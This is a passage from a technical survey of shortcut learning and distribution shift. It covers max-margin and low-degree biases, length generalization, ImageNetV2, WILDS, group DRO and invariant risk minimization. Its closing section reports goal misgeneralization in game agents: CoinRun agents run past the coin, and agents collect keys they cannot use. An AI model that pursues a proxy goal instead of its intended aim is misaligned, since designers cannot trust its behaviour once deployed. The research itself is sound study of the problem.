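| Clear camel on sand | Yes | 4 | 2.2 |
| Clear camel on grass | Yes | 4 | 1 |
| Ambiguous camel on grass | No | 1 | −0.2 |

Both rules classify the whole training set correctly. The background rule's weights have length 0.5 and the shape rule's have length 1, so the max-margin classifier uses the background and labels an ambiguous camel on grass a cow. If the training set had included even one such camel, the shape rule would have had the smallest weights of any rule that fits.

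The general result depends on a ratio, r. It is the length of the weights needed to classify the minority examples (those where the shortcut disagrees with the label) from the reliable features, divided by the length needed to classify all the examples. If the shortcut takes the values 1 and −1, its weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed on images of digits that more examples require longer weights, so a small minority makes r small. At r = 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8. Flipping the shortcut from 1 to −1 then lowers a score by at least 1.6, so a score of 1 becomes −0.6 or lower.

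The other reason is statistical, and applies even where the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction p of the examples, the first steps of gradient descent increase its weight in proportion to 2p − 1. Later steps correct this, but they shrink as the loss shrinks, so the shortcut's share of the score falls only like 1/ln t, where t is the number of training steps. At that rate, the share at step one thousand does not halve until step one million. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues copied the majority examples, in which the shortcut agrees with the label, until they outnumbered the minority 10 to 1. Copying examples does not change the geometry, yet neural networks trained on this data depended more on the shortcut than networks trained on balanced data.

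Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a positive weight on the shortcut need not do much harm, but they gave an example in which it does. The input has 300 features. One equals the label, another is a shortcut ten times as large that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 are random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly. In the test data, the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, and the model's accuracy fell below 40%, which is worse than chance.

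The model had used the shortcut for the 900 or so examples where it worked and memorised the noise in the rest. This takes smaller weights than relying on the feature that equals the label, because the shortcut is so large and 298 noise features are easily enough to tell about a hundred examples apart. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier does this whenever the exceptions are few enough and the shortcut and the number of features are large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than there are examples, so having too many parameters is not the cause.

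Unlike the XOR failure, this one would have shown up in an ordinary held-out test. Test accuracy was about 90% on inputs where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it did not, which averages to roughly 84% in the training proportions. Training also covers every kind of input that appears in deployment. The exceptions go from 10% of inputs to 90%, so the density ratio is only 9, and by the bound err_Q(h) ≤ B · err_P(h), enough data would fix the model. The bias toward small weights causes errors while data are scarce. A learner that looked for a single feature would have found the right one from these 1,000 examples, because no other feature fits them all.

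Puli and colleagues tested their diagnosis by changing the loss to pull all the scores toward the same value. When there are fewer features than examples, only the reliable feature can give every example the same score. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is a shortcut, accuracy on the group where the model did worst rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, depending on the version of the loss.

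### How much data does it take to drop a shortcut?

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression. The learner chooses the rule that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe both the rule and the labels it does not predict. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while the true rule takes 200 bits and is always right. Recording the shortcut's exceptions takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the true rule gives the shorter total description after about 405 examples.

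On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor. More data can therefore rule out a trivial shortcut. It can also do harm if the unreliable cue is the complicated one, because a learner adopts that cue only when there is enough data to justify its longer description. If the shortcut has no exceptions in training, as with XOR, the learner has none to encode and chooses the simpler rule however much data there is.

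In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues tested that last case with inputs that each joined two pictures, a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck, so that either picture alone was enough to give the label. Every network they trained relied on the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change its answers. Larger networks and several standard remedies did not help. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) ranks the components a network has learned and finds that networks generally do learn the vehicle, even though the digit dominated the answers in the earlier tests. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) likewise finds that the labels a network is biased toward learning can depend on the shortcut and the reliable feature together. The claim that networks learn only the simplest feature was therefore too strong, but learning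 a feature does not help if the network's answers do not depend on it.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

If a learner's bias always selected the same rule, training it twice would produce the same mistakes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things.

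| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies performed almost equally well on ordinary images, but their results were 24 times as far apart on pixelated ones. A copy's small advantage on ordinary images did not predict how well it would do on the altered ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many models that do equally well on the training distribution. They found the same pattern in ten models that diagnose eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test set.

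In these image tests, most of the accuracy loss was common to all the copies, so the seed explains only part of the failure. The altered photographs may also lack some of the information needed to identify the object. D'Amour and colleagues give a cleaner example, in which the learner has exactly the right model and noiseless data. The model is the standard one for an epidemic, in which an infected person passes the disease on at rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, nearly everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the learner can infer almost nothing else from the early data.

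An epidemic with a transmission rate of β = 0.8 per day and an infectious period of D = 2 days grows at 0.3 per day, as does one with β = 0.35 and D = 20. But at the peak, about 8% of the population is infected in the first epidemic and about 58% in the second. In one set of simulations, models that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, and the starting guess for D determined the prediction. Forecasters therefore use other evidence, such as how long patients stay infectious.

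### Rules of the lowest degree

When the inputs are yes-or-no values (bits), researchers can list every rule that fits and see which one a network has learned. Writing each bit as 1 or −1 turns the XOR of two bits into their product and every rule into a polynomial. A rule's *degree* is the largest number of bits multiplied together in one term.

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) trained networks on all inputs except those in one region. In one task, the input had 15 bits, each 1 or −1, and the correct output was x0·x1. Training left out every input with both x0 and x1 equal to −1. On all the other inputs, x0·x1 equals x0 + x1 − 1, which has degree 1. On the missing inputs, the correct output is 1, but the degree-1 formula gives −3. Averaged over ten runs, a transformer, the type of network behind current language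 models, learned almost exactly x0 + x1 − 1. Abbe and colleagues also prove that some simpler models approach the lowest-degree rule that fits.

In the two-bit example, this bias correctly picks x1, which has degree 1, over XOR, which has degree 2, but it would make the same choice if XOR were the true rule. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves more generally that the lowest-degree rule that fits never uses a bit that stayed fixed in training, so it cannot equal a true rule that depends on such a bit.

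The bias has exceptions even in these small tasks. Abbe and colleagues tested transformers in which each position attends only to earlier ones and has no other information about its place. The target was again a product of two bits, one of them fixed in training. The network gave the true product a weight of about 0.5 for two of the eight placements of these bits, and 0.15 or less for the other six. Ordinary fully connected networks also learned mixtures of the two formulas.

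Later work has strengthened the case for this idea but has not settled it. Lintilhac (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, says the earlier evidence was limited to experiments and much simpler architectures. He proves that transformers generalize well on low-degree targets, but the proof assumes an idealized learner that looks for solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) uses four of the original tasks to examine whether transformers follow the bias or keep the higher-degree terms of the true rule.

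Other measures of simplicity give different predictions. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) studies *sensitivity*, the number of single-symbol changes to an input that would alter the output. It proves that on long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights practically always has some input where no single change alters the output. The function FIRST, which reports the first symbol, has no such input, so the theory predicts that transformers are effectively unable to learn it. Yet FIRST is about as simple as a rule can be by sparsity and degree, and in experiments transformers do learn it at practical lengths. Goodman's difficulty therefore remains in a technical form, because we can't use "choose the simplest rule" to make predictions until we define what is simple for the particular learner.

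### Training on short inputs and testing on long ones

Addition has one right answer for numbers of any length, but a training set contains only numbers up to some length. *Length generalization* is success on inputs longer than any in training. These longer inputs have zero probability in training, and the problem meets the strict assumptions whenever the network can represent the rule at all lengths.

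In 2021, Nogueira and colleagues found that language models of 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained to add 15-digit numbers, could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers, however, could add 60-digit ones. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, cite the study as evidence that neither model size nor the number of examples is the critical factor.

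Low-degree bias explains some failures. The parity of a string of 1s and −1s is the product of all its bits, and we can define the string's length as the number of −1s in it. If a learner trains only on strings of length r or less, some polynomial of degree r or less fits the training data perfectly. Abbe and colleagues prove that for parity on k bits, the lowest-degree polynomial that fits has a mean squared error greater than the square of (k−1 choose r). With 15 bits and r = 6, that bound is about 9 million, although every correct output is 1 or −1. When they trained a network on 15-bit parity, the shorter the training strings were, the less of the true product it learned.

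However, addition and parity are both simple to write as programs, and another line of work measures simplicity by program length. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalize to longer inputs exactly when a short program solves the task in RASP-L, a small language for expressing what transformers compute. In 2025, Huang and colleagues proved a version of this for a related language, C-RASP. They showed that an idealized learner finds the right rule once its training strings are long enough, but their proof doesn't specify that length.

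Yang and colleagues show that no general formula gives that length. Suppose a learner sees the correct label of every string up to length N and knows a limit on the true program's size. Some N is always enough to identify what the program computes, because there are finitely many programs within the limit and any two that compute different things differ on some string. But no algorithm can compute a sufficient N from the size limit, even for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers. The proof turns any polynomial equation into a program that accepts some string only if the equation has a whole-number solution, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has one.

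The result applies to transformers whose numerical precision grows with the input. Real computers use fixed precision, and for fixed-precision transformers a bound does exist. Training strings whose length is exponential in the size of the program are enough and, in the worst case, necessary.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, turn this into a guarantee for limited data. They assume that a fixed-precision transformer without position labels computes the true rule. For any learned network of the same kind, they consider a machine that reads the input symbol by symbol and records whether the learned and true networks have disagreed yet. They show that this machine never returns to a state it has left and changes state at most C times, where C depends on the sizes of the two networks. So if the two networks agree on every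 string up to length C, they agree on all strings.

If the learner sees only N random strings of length up to K, over an alphabet of s symbols, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on strings of any greater length is at most

(s/(s − 1)) · B / (N · a(K))

B grows with the size of the networks and with ln(1/δ). a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K tries when each try succeeds with probability 1/s, because each new symbol has at least that chance of moving the machine to its next state. With two symbols and C = 10, the formula gives:

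| Longest training string, K | a(K) | Strings needed, relative to very long ones |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | No guarantee |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 0.151 | 6.6 |
| 20 | 0.588 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 0.9997 | 1.0 |

Increasing the string length from 10 symbols to 20 cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600, and going from 20 to 40 cuts it by less than half again. Below length 10, no number of strings is enough for the guarantee, as with the missing inputs in the XOR example. With enough strings of length 10 or more, the learner is right about strings it could never have seen, as the linear learner was about x2 = 5. Henry and colleagues tested networks on strings five times as long as those in training, and also found that, for a fixed total number of symbols, training on fewer, longer strings could work better than training on more, shorter ones.

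Henry and colleagues give two upper limits on C, and both are far larger for a large language model. With 32 layers, a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols, 16-bit arithmetic and attention heads of 64 dimensions, both exceed 10^100. A particular task may need a much smaller C. The only lower limit they prove for the worst case grows in proportion to the number of layers and to the number of values the arithmetic can represent, so the gap between the upper and lower limits is enormous.

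## Do varied data and robust training methods close the gap?

Training on longer strings can rule out mistakes that no number of short strings would. For photographs and medical scans, we have no theorem for determining which inputs would do the same. Researchers have therefore tried collecting more varied data and changing the training procedure so that learners rely less on patterns that may not hold in new data. To compare these approaches, they need realistic shifts and a way to measure robustness.

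### A second ImageNet test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to produce as little shift as possible by repeating the process that had produced ImageNet's test photographs. They took new pictures from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions, and chose 10,000 images. Every model they tested did worse on the new set, ImageNetV2, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss equal to about five years of progress at the time.

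With 10,000 images, chance explains a point or two at most. Another suspect was overfitting to the old test set, which researchers had used for almost ten years to choose between models. In that case, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, the results followed a straight line:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old images came with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, and they could recover almost the original accuracies by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

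Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that people do about equally well on both sets. So the new photographs still contain the information that determines the label, but the models lost accuracy on them. Harder photographs were probably rare in training rather than absent, and more data can fix that kind of shift.

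### Effective robustness

The straight line also shows why accuracy on shifted images is a poor measure of robustness, since any improvement in ordinary accuracy raises it. Taori and colleagues define *effective robustness* as the accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. β(x) is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models usually reach when their standard accuracy is x. By Recht and colleagues' line, a model that gets 80% of the old images right should get 68.6% of the new ones right. If it gets 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points. (Taori and colleagues fit their lines on a transformed scale, but the idea is the same.)

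A method can raise effective robustness (ρ) while lowering accuracy on both the standard and shifted tests, so a high ρ does not make a model useful. For example, networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately chosen pixel changes had an average ρ of 6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames. But the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network with ordinary training.

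### New hospitals, cameras and drawing styles

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which every example comes from a known domain, such as a hospital, a camera or a user. In some, the test domains are absent from training. For example, a model might learn to find tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals and then be tested on slides from another. In others, every test domain also occurs in training, and the model is scored on the domain where its accuracy is lowest, which might be online comments that mention a particular demographic group. A new hospital may produce inputs unlike any in training, whereas a shift between known groups only changes how common each group is.

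A new domain may also be harder in itself. In one dataset, models must find heads of wheat in photographs, with training fields in Europe and test fields in North America, and densely planted wheat is hard to count anywhere. To account for this, Koh and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of both regions. It scored 63.3% on the test fields, while the model trained only on European fields scored 49.6%, so the 13.7-point difference comes from the training data.

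WILDS uses datasets chosen for their large drops in performance and leaves out others where real shifts did little damage, including restaurant reviews by new users. It therefore cannot show how often a shift causes trouble.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark for comparing training methods. Each of its seven image datasets has several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons of the same kinds of object. A model trains on all but one domain and is tested on the one left out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same networks and the same number of tuning attempts, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

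### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a rare group counts for little. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Let L_g(h) be the average loss of rule h on group g, and p_g that group's share of the training data:

- average-loss training chooses h to minimize Σ_g p_g · L_g(h)
- group DRO chooses h to minimize max_g L_g(h)

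Group distributionally robust optimization assumes that someone has divided the training data into the groups that matter and that deployment data will be some mixture of those groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the worst group's loss.

In the example of the straight line fitted to y = x², the training data can be split into two groups. The majority group contains the inputs 0 and 1, each 45% of the training set, and the minority group contains the input 2, the remaining 10%.

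| Training | Predictions at 0, 1 and 2 | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | −0.21, 1.42, 3.05 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Worst group | −0.30, 1.61, 3.52 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Group DRO moves the line toward the rare input until the two losses are equal. Ordinary fitting would give the same line if the input 2 made up 24% of the training set. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues prove in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that this equivalence holds quite generally, so training for the worst group amounts to importance weighting with weights that the procedure computes.

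Like the weights, the choice of objective makes no difference if the learner can represent quadratics. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found the same in large networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In one task, the networks had to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so a network could do well on average by using gender as a clue.

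| How training was limited | Loss minimized | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | Average | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Standard settings | Worst group | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | Average | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | Worst group | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Average | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Early stopping | Worst group | 91.8% | 88.3% |

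With standard settings, both networks fitted practically every training photograph, so both objectives were already near their minimum. A strong penalty or an early stop prevented a perfect fit. The network then had to make some mistakes in training, and the objective determined which group they fell on. (On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% even with standard settings, so the two objectives do not always lead to the same network.)

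*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves that, in linear models and very wide networks with more parameters than examples, group DRO and other reweighting methods end up with nearly the same model as plain training. In a linear model, each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. Reweighting changes the multiples, but if the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination of them fits every label. *Contextures* (2025), which restates the result, notes that deleting examples would change the outcome.

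Group DRO therefore helps mainly when a model cannot fit every group perfectly, because its capacity is limited (sometimes deliberately) or because the data are noisy. It cannot choose between rules that already fit every group. In the XOR example, x2 is 0 in every possible training group, so XOR and x1 both have a worst-group loss of zero.

### A predictor that suits every environment

*Invariant risk minimization*, or IRM, uses differences between training environments to identify stable patterns. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with two features, X1 and X2. The label is Y = X1 + noise, and X2 is Y plus extra noise of variance 1. In one environment, X1 and the noise in Y both have variance 10, and in the other both have variance 20.

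| Variance | Best weight on X1, using both features | Best weight on X2, using both features | Best weight on X1, using it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 |

Plain training relies on X2, which matches Y more closely than X1 does. But the best weights for X1 and X2 together differ between the two environments, while the best weight for X1 alone is the same in both. If something in deployment sets X2 to a million, a model that uses X2 fails badly, while a model that uses only X1 is unaffected. Group DRO does not help, because training on any weighted average of the two environments still favors X2.

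IRM splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With L_e for the loss in environment e, it chooses Φ and w to

minimize Σ_e L_e(w∘Φ), provided that w minimizes L_e(w∘Φ) in every training environment e

The condition excludes X2 because no single w is best for it in both environments. IRM assumes that the right features have the same relation to the label everywhere, and that the training environments differ enough to expose the wrong ones. Since the condition is hard to enforce exactly, the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty:

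minimize Σ_e [ L_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of L_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

If rescaling the predictions would improve them in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the penalty is positive.

The example depends on noise. If Y were exactly X1, the best weights would be 1 and 0 in both environments, and plain training would find them. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that under covariate shift, IRM and plain training approach the same solution and need similar amounts of data. IRM has the advantage when a feature such as X2 is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it, so that the relation between the full input and the label changes between environments.

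When the target is a fixed, noise-free rule, any learned rule with zero loss in every training environment also meets IRM's condition, since no other w can achieve a lower loss. Both x1 and XOR therefore meet it. An environment with x2 = 1 would rule out XOR, but plain training on the pooled data would then rule it out too.

### When invariant risk minimization fails

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) found that IRM can fail even with the kind of noise it is meant for. The paper reduces Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, to two bits, one for the digit's shape and one for its colour. In one case where IRM works, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time everywhere, while colour agrees 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and only 10% in deployment. A model trained the ordinary way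 predicts from colour and is wrong on 90% of inputs in deployment, whereas a model trained with IRM predicts from shape and is wrong on 25%.

They then made shape agree with the label 90% of the time, and colour agree 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. When colour again agreed only 10% of the time in deployment, the squared-error loss was 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for plain training, and 0.38 for a version of IRM that, like the practical method, only checks rescaling. This check was too weak to exclude a predictor that relied on colour more than the one from plain training did.

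Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that exact IRM also has limits, even with unlimited data from each environment. In their linear model, IRM finds the right predictor if and only if there are more training environments than features that vary between them. In the nonlinear case, they construct a "grue"-like predictor that behaves almost exactly like the right one near the training environments and like one from plain training everywhere else. This predictor comes very close to the optimum of the penalized objective, yet it can be wrong on almost every input when a correlation reverses.

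Gaps in the training data are an obstacle as well as noise. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) proves that no method can guarantee success in linear classification if the stable features take values in deployment that training did not cover. A guarantee is possible in linear regression because two exact measurements can determine a line for all inputs, as they did for x2 = 5. In classification, many boundaries can separate the same two groups of points.

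### Plain training on the benchmarks

On DomainBed, no method beat the average accuracy of plain training by more than one point. The table gives some of the 2020 results. CORAL makes the means and covariances of the features match across domains.

| Method | Seven datasets, tuned on training domains | Colored MNIST, tuned on training domains | Colored MNIST, tuned on the hidden domain |
|---|---|---|---|
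| Plain training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

IRM did much better on Colored MNIST when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used the hidden domain to choose settings such as λ. A real user can't do this because they have no labels from deployment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings, and that this choice requires an assumption about how deployment will differ.

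They suspect that plain training did so well because they used a larger network, varied the training images and tuned carefully. *ERM++* (2023) went further by improving the length of training, the starting weights and the regularization. With one network it raised accuracy by more than 5% over earlier versions of plain training, and with another by more than 15%. It also beat every specialised method on the DomainBed datasets at the time.

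The results on WILDS were similar. The first column of figures shows the score for plain training without the shift. The metric varies by dataset, but higher is always better.

| Task | No shift | Plain training | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animals, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Land use, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
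| Product reviews, 10th-percentile user | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Both methods helped with toxic comments, where every group occurs in training but some are rare. Koh and colleagues attribute IRM's gain there to their implementation, which sampled the rare groups more often. The training data contains no examples from the new hospital or the new cameras, so reweighting it cannot supply them.

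### What made CLIP robust?

Broad pretraining changes the training distribution rather than the objective. The learner first minimizes a loss on a distribution P′ that is much wider than P, possibly for a different task, and then adapts to the task at hand. The assumption is that P′ varies in the ways deployment data will, or at least in enough ways to rule out the mistakes the learner would otherwise make. This can help even when the correct rule is fixed and noise-free, because a new kind of input can eliminate rules that fit all the old ones.

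Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some technique meant to improve robustness. Only training on more varied data helped against several natural shifts, and the gains in 2020 were small and uneven. They measured these gains as effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted data beyond what its accuracy on the standard test set predicts. A network trained on 11,000 categories of image gained 2.1 percentage points, one trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5, and another trained on 300 million images scored slightly below the predicted accuracy.

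CLIP, a model from OpenAI that learns to match images with their captions, had much larger gains in robustness. It differed from earlier models in its loss function, its use of captions and its training images, so any of these might have been responsible. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested these separately. The number of images, the captions and the loss function did not account for the robustness, but replacing captioned ImageNet photographs with photographs from another collection, YFCC, changed it substantially.

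This is good evidence that the choice of images matters, though crediting their variety is an interpretation. A broad collection may simply improve coverage by containing more pictures that resemble the shifted test images. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described it as an open question which of CLIP's differences mattered most. It also cited work from 2021 in which models with enough training data reached human-level robustness to natural shifts.

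Designers can add some variety themselves by cropping, recolouring or flipping the training images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe this as removing features, since a network that sees the same cow in many colours learns to ignore colour. As with the greyscale camera in the maze, the designer has to guess which feature to remove.

### When training on the deployment distribution is worse

Varied data may help by bringing training closer to deployment, but even a sample from deployment itself is not always the best training set. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing When Learning* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) shows this even for a fixed rule without noise. Earlier work had found cases where a particular learning method did better with mismatched data, but a better method might have removed the advantage. Pérez-Guijarro instead allows the best efficient learner for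 each training distribution, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the input.

The inputs are strings of n bits, and a hidden n-bit key determines the rule. Anyone with the key can quickly compute the label of any input. Without the key, no efficient program can distinguish the labels from coin flips. Cryptographers can build such families of rules if *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, although much of cryptography relies on them.

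Pérez-Guijarro then changes the labels of just n inputs so that the first input's label is the first bit of the key, the second input's label is the second bit, and so on.

Suppose n is 100 and every string is equally likely in deployment. If training examples come from this same distribution, each has about an 8 in 10^29 chance of being one of the special inputs, so the learner will practically never see one and can do little better than guess. If training instead draws only from the 100 special inputs, 921 examples give at least a 99% chance of seeing them all. The learner can then read off the key and label every string correctly, even though almost none of the strings that occur in deployment could have appeared in training.

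The result depends on the limit on computing time. There are only 2^100 possible rules, so by the formula for finite hypothesis spaces, about 7,231 examples from deployment are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that any rule that fits them all is wrong at most 1% of the time. But finding such a rule might require trying a huge number of keys.

Another version of the proof encodes the information in how often each training input occurs, but it's possible that no efficient program can produce such a training set. The version with special inputs avoids this problem. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that this version works because a few labelled examples are far more informative than the rest, and leaves open whether more natural problems have this property. The training set in the example is extremely narrow, so the theorem supports using informative examples rather than varied ones.

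### Can a training set be varied enough?

The best argument for scale and variety is that a training set only has to eliminate the wrong rules the learner would otherwise choose, not contain every situation. Two examples were enough for the linear learner, and strings of moderate length can be enough for a transformer. The wheat model trained on both regions did much better on the North American fields, so the network could represent a better rule but had lacked the data to find it. Large networks trained on broad data match human robustness on some image shifts, which suggests that the rules they learn are often the right ones. Each failure in deployment can also supply examples for the next training set. By contrast, years of work on specialised objectives had produced little that careful plain training could not match.

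However, the number of possible situations grows much faster than any data set. Thirty conditions that can each be present or absent produce more than a billion combinations, and each additional condition doubles that number. A learner that handled each condition separately would not need to see every combination, but the camel classifier did not separate shape from background. More data may also add little variety. Some models that Taori and colleagues tested had trained on 100 times as much data as the standard ImageNet set but were no more robust than the trend predicted.

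A designer also cannot tell from the training data what is missing from it. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) gives a way to bound the error outside the training distribution by matching each deployment input with nearby training inputs and comparing their labels. But this needs labelled examples from deployment, and the bound is useful only if the learned rule's output changes slowly between neighbouring inputs. Before deployment, the designer still has to guess what to vary, and a designer who has only seen x2 = 0 has no particular reason to look for an input with x2 = 1.

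## Does a correct training signal teach the intended aim?

In a video game, researchers can hold one feature fixed throughout training and then change it. Because the reward is code, they can also run it on the changed game to see how it scores the agent's behaviour there. This makes it easier to tell whether the reward was correct than with language models, where people often have to guess what the training signal would have favoured.

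### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple arcade game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the level, and no points for anything else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The game generates a new layout for each level, so the agents had to learn general running and jumping skills and could not memorize a route.

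The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies. Agents trained with several different random seeds behaved this way.

The reward counts as correct because the agent gets it for reaching the coin, wherever the coin is. An agent that misses the coin and stops at the far wall gets nothing, so the objective did not reward what the agents did. Only the inputs changed between training and testing. The agents could also have learned the right behaviour, because agents of the same kind learned it when Langosco and colleagues changed the training levels.

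When just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin far more often in the test, and raising that share helped further. The density ratio may explain this. If we count whole levels as inputs, levels with a coin in the middle have zero probability in the original training set, so the ratio is infinite. At 2%, the ratio is 50, so an agent that misses the coin on 0.1% of training levels can miss it on at most 5% of test levels.

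Even the agents that had only seen coins at the far right did not ignore the coin completely. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would touch it by accident, and the real agents touched it slightly more often than that.

### Cheese, keys and yellow lines

Agents in a maze experiment needed much more varied training. The first agent was a mouse that learned to find cheese in the upper right corner, and it still went there when the cheese was placed elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each new agent. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese. As with the networks that used a background to recognize camels, a feature can influence the result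 even when it is unreliable in the training data.

In another game, the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest. It earns reward only by opening chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it opened chests.

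The reward is again correct, but this time the agent had seen keys, chests and mazes before the test, and only their proportions changed.

A third experiment shows that a reward can be ambiguous even in a game. After learning to find a yellow diagonal line, the agent was tested with a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines. The rewarded object in training was both yellow and a line, so the reward doesn't determine which property should count when an object has only one of them.

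### What had the CoinRun agent learned?

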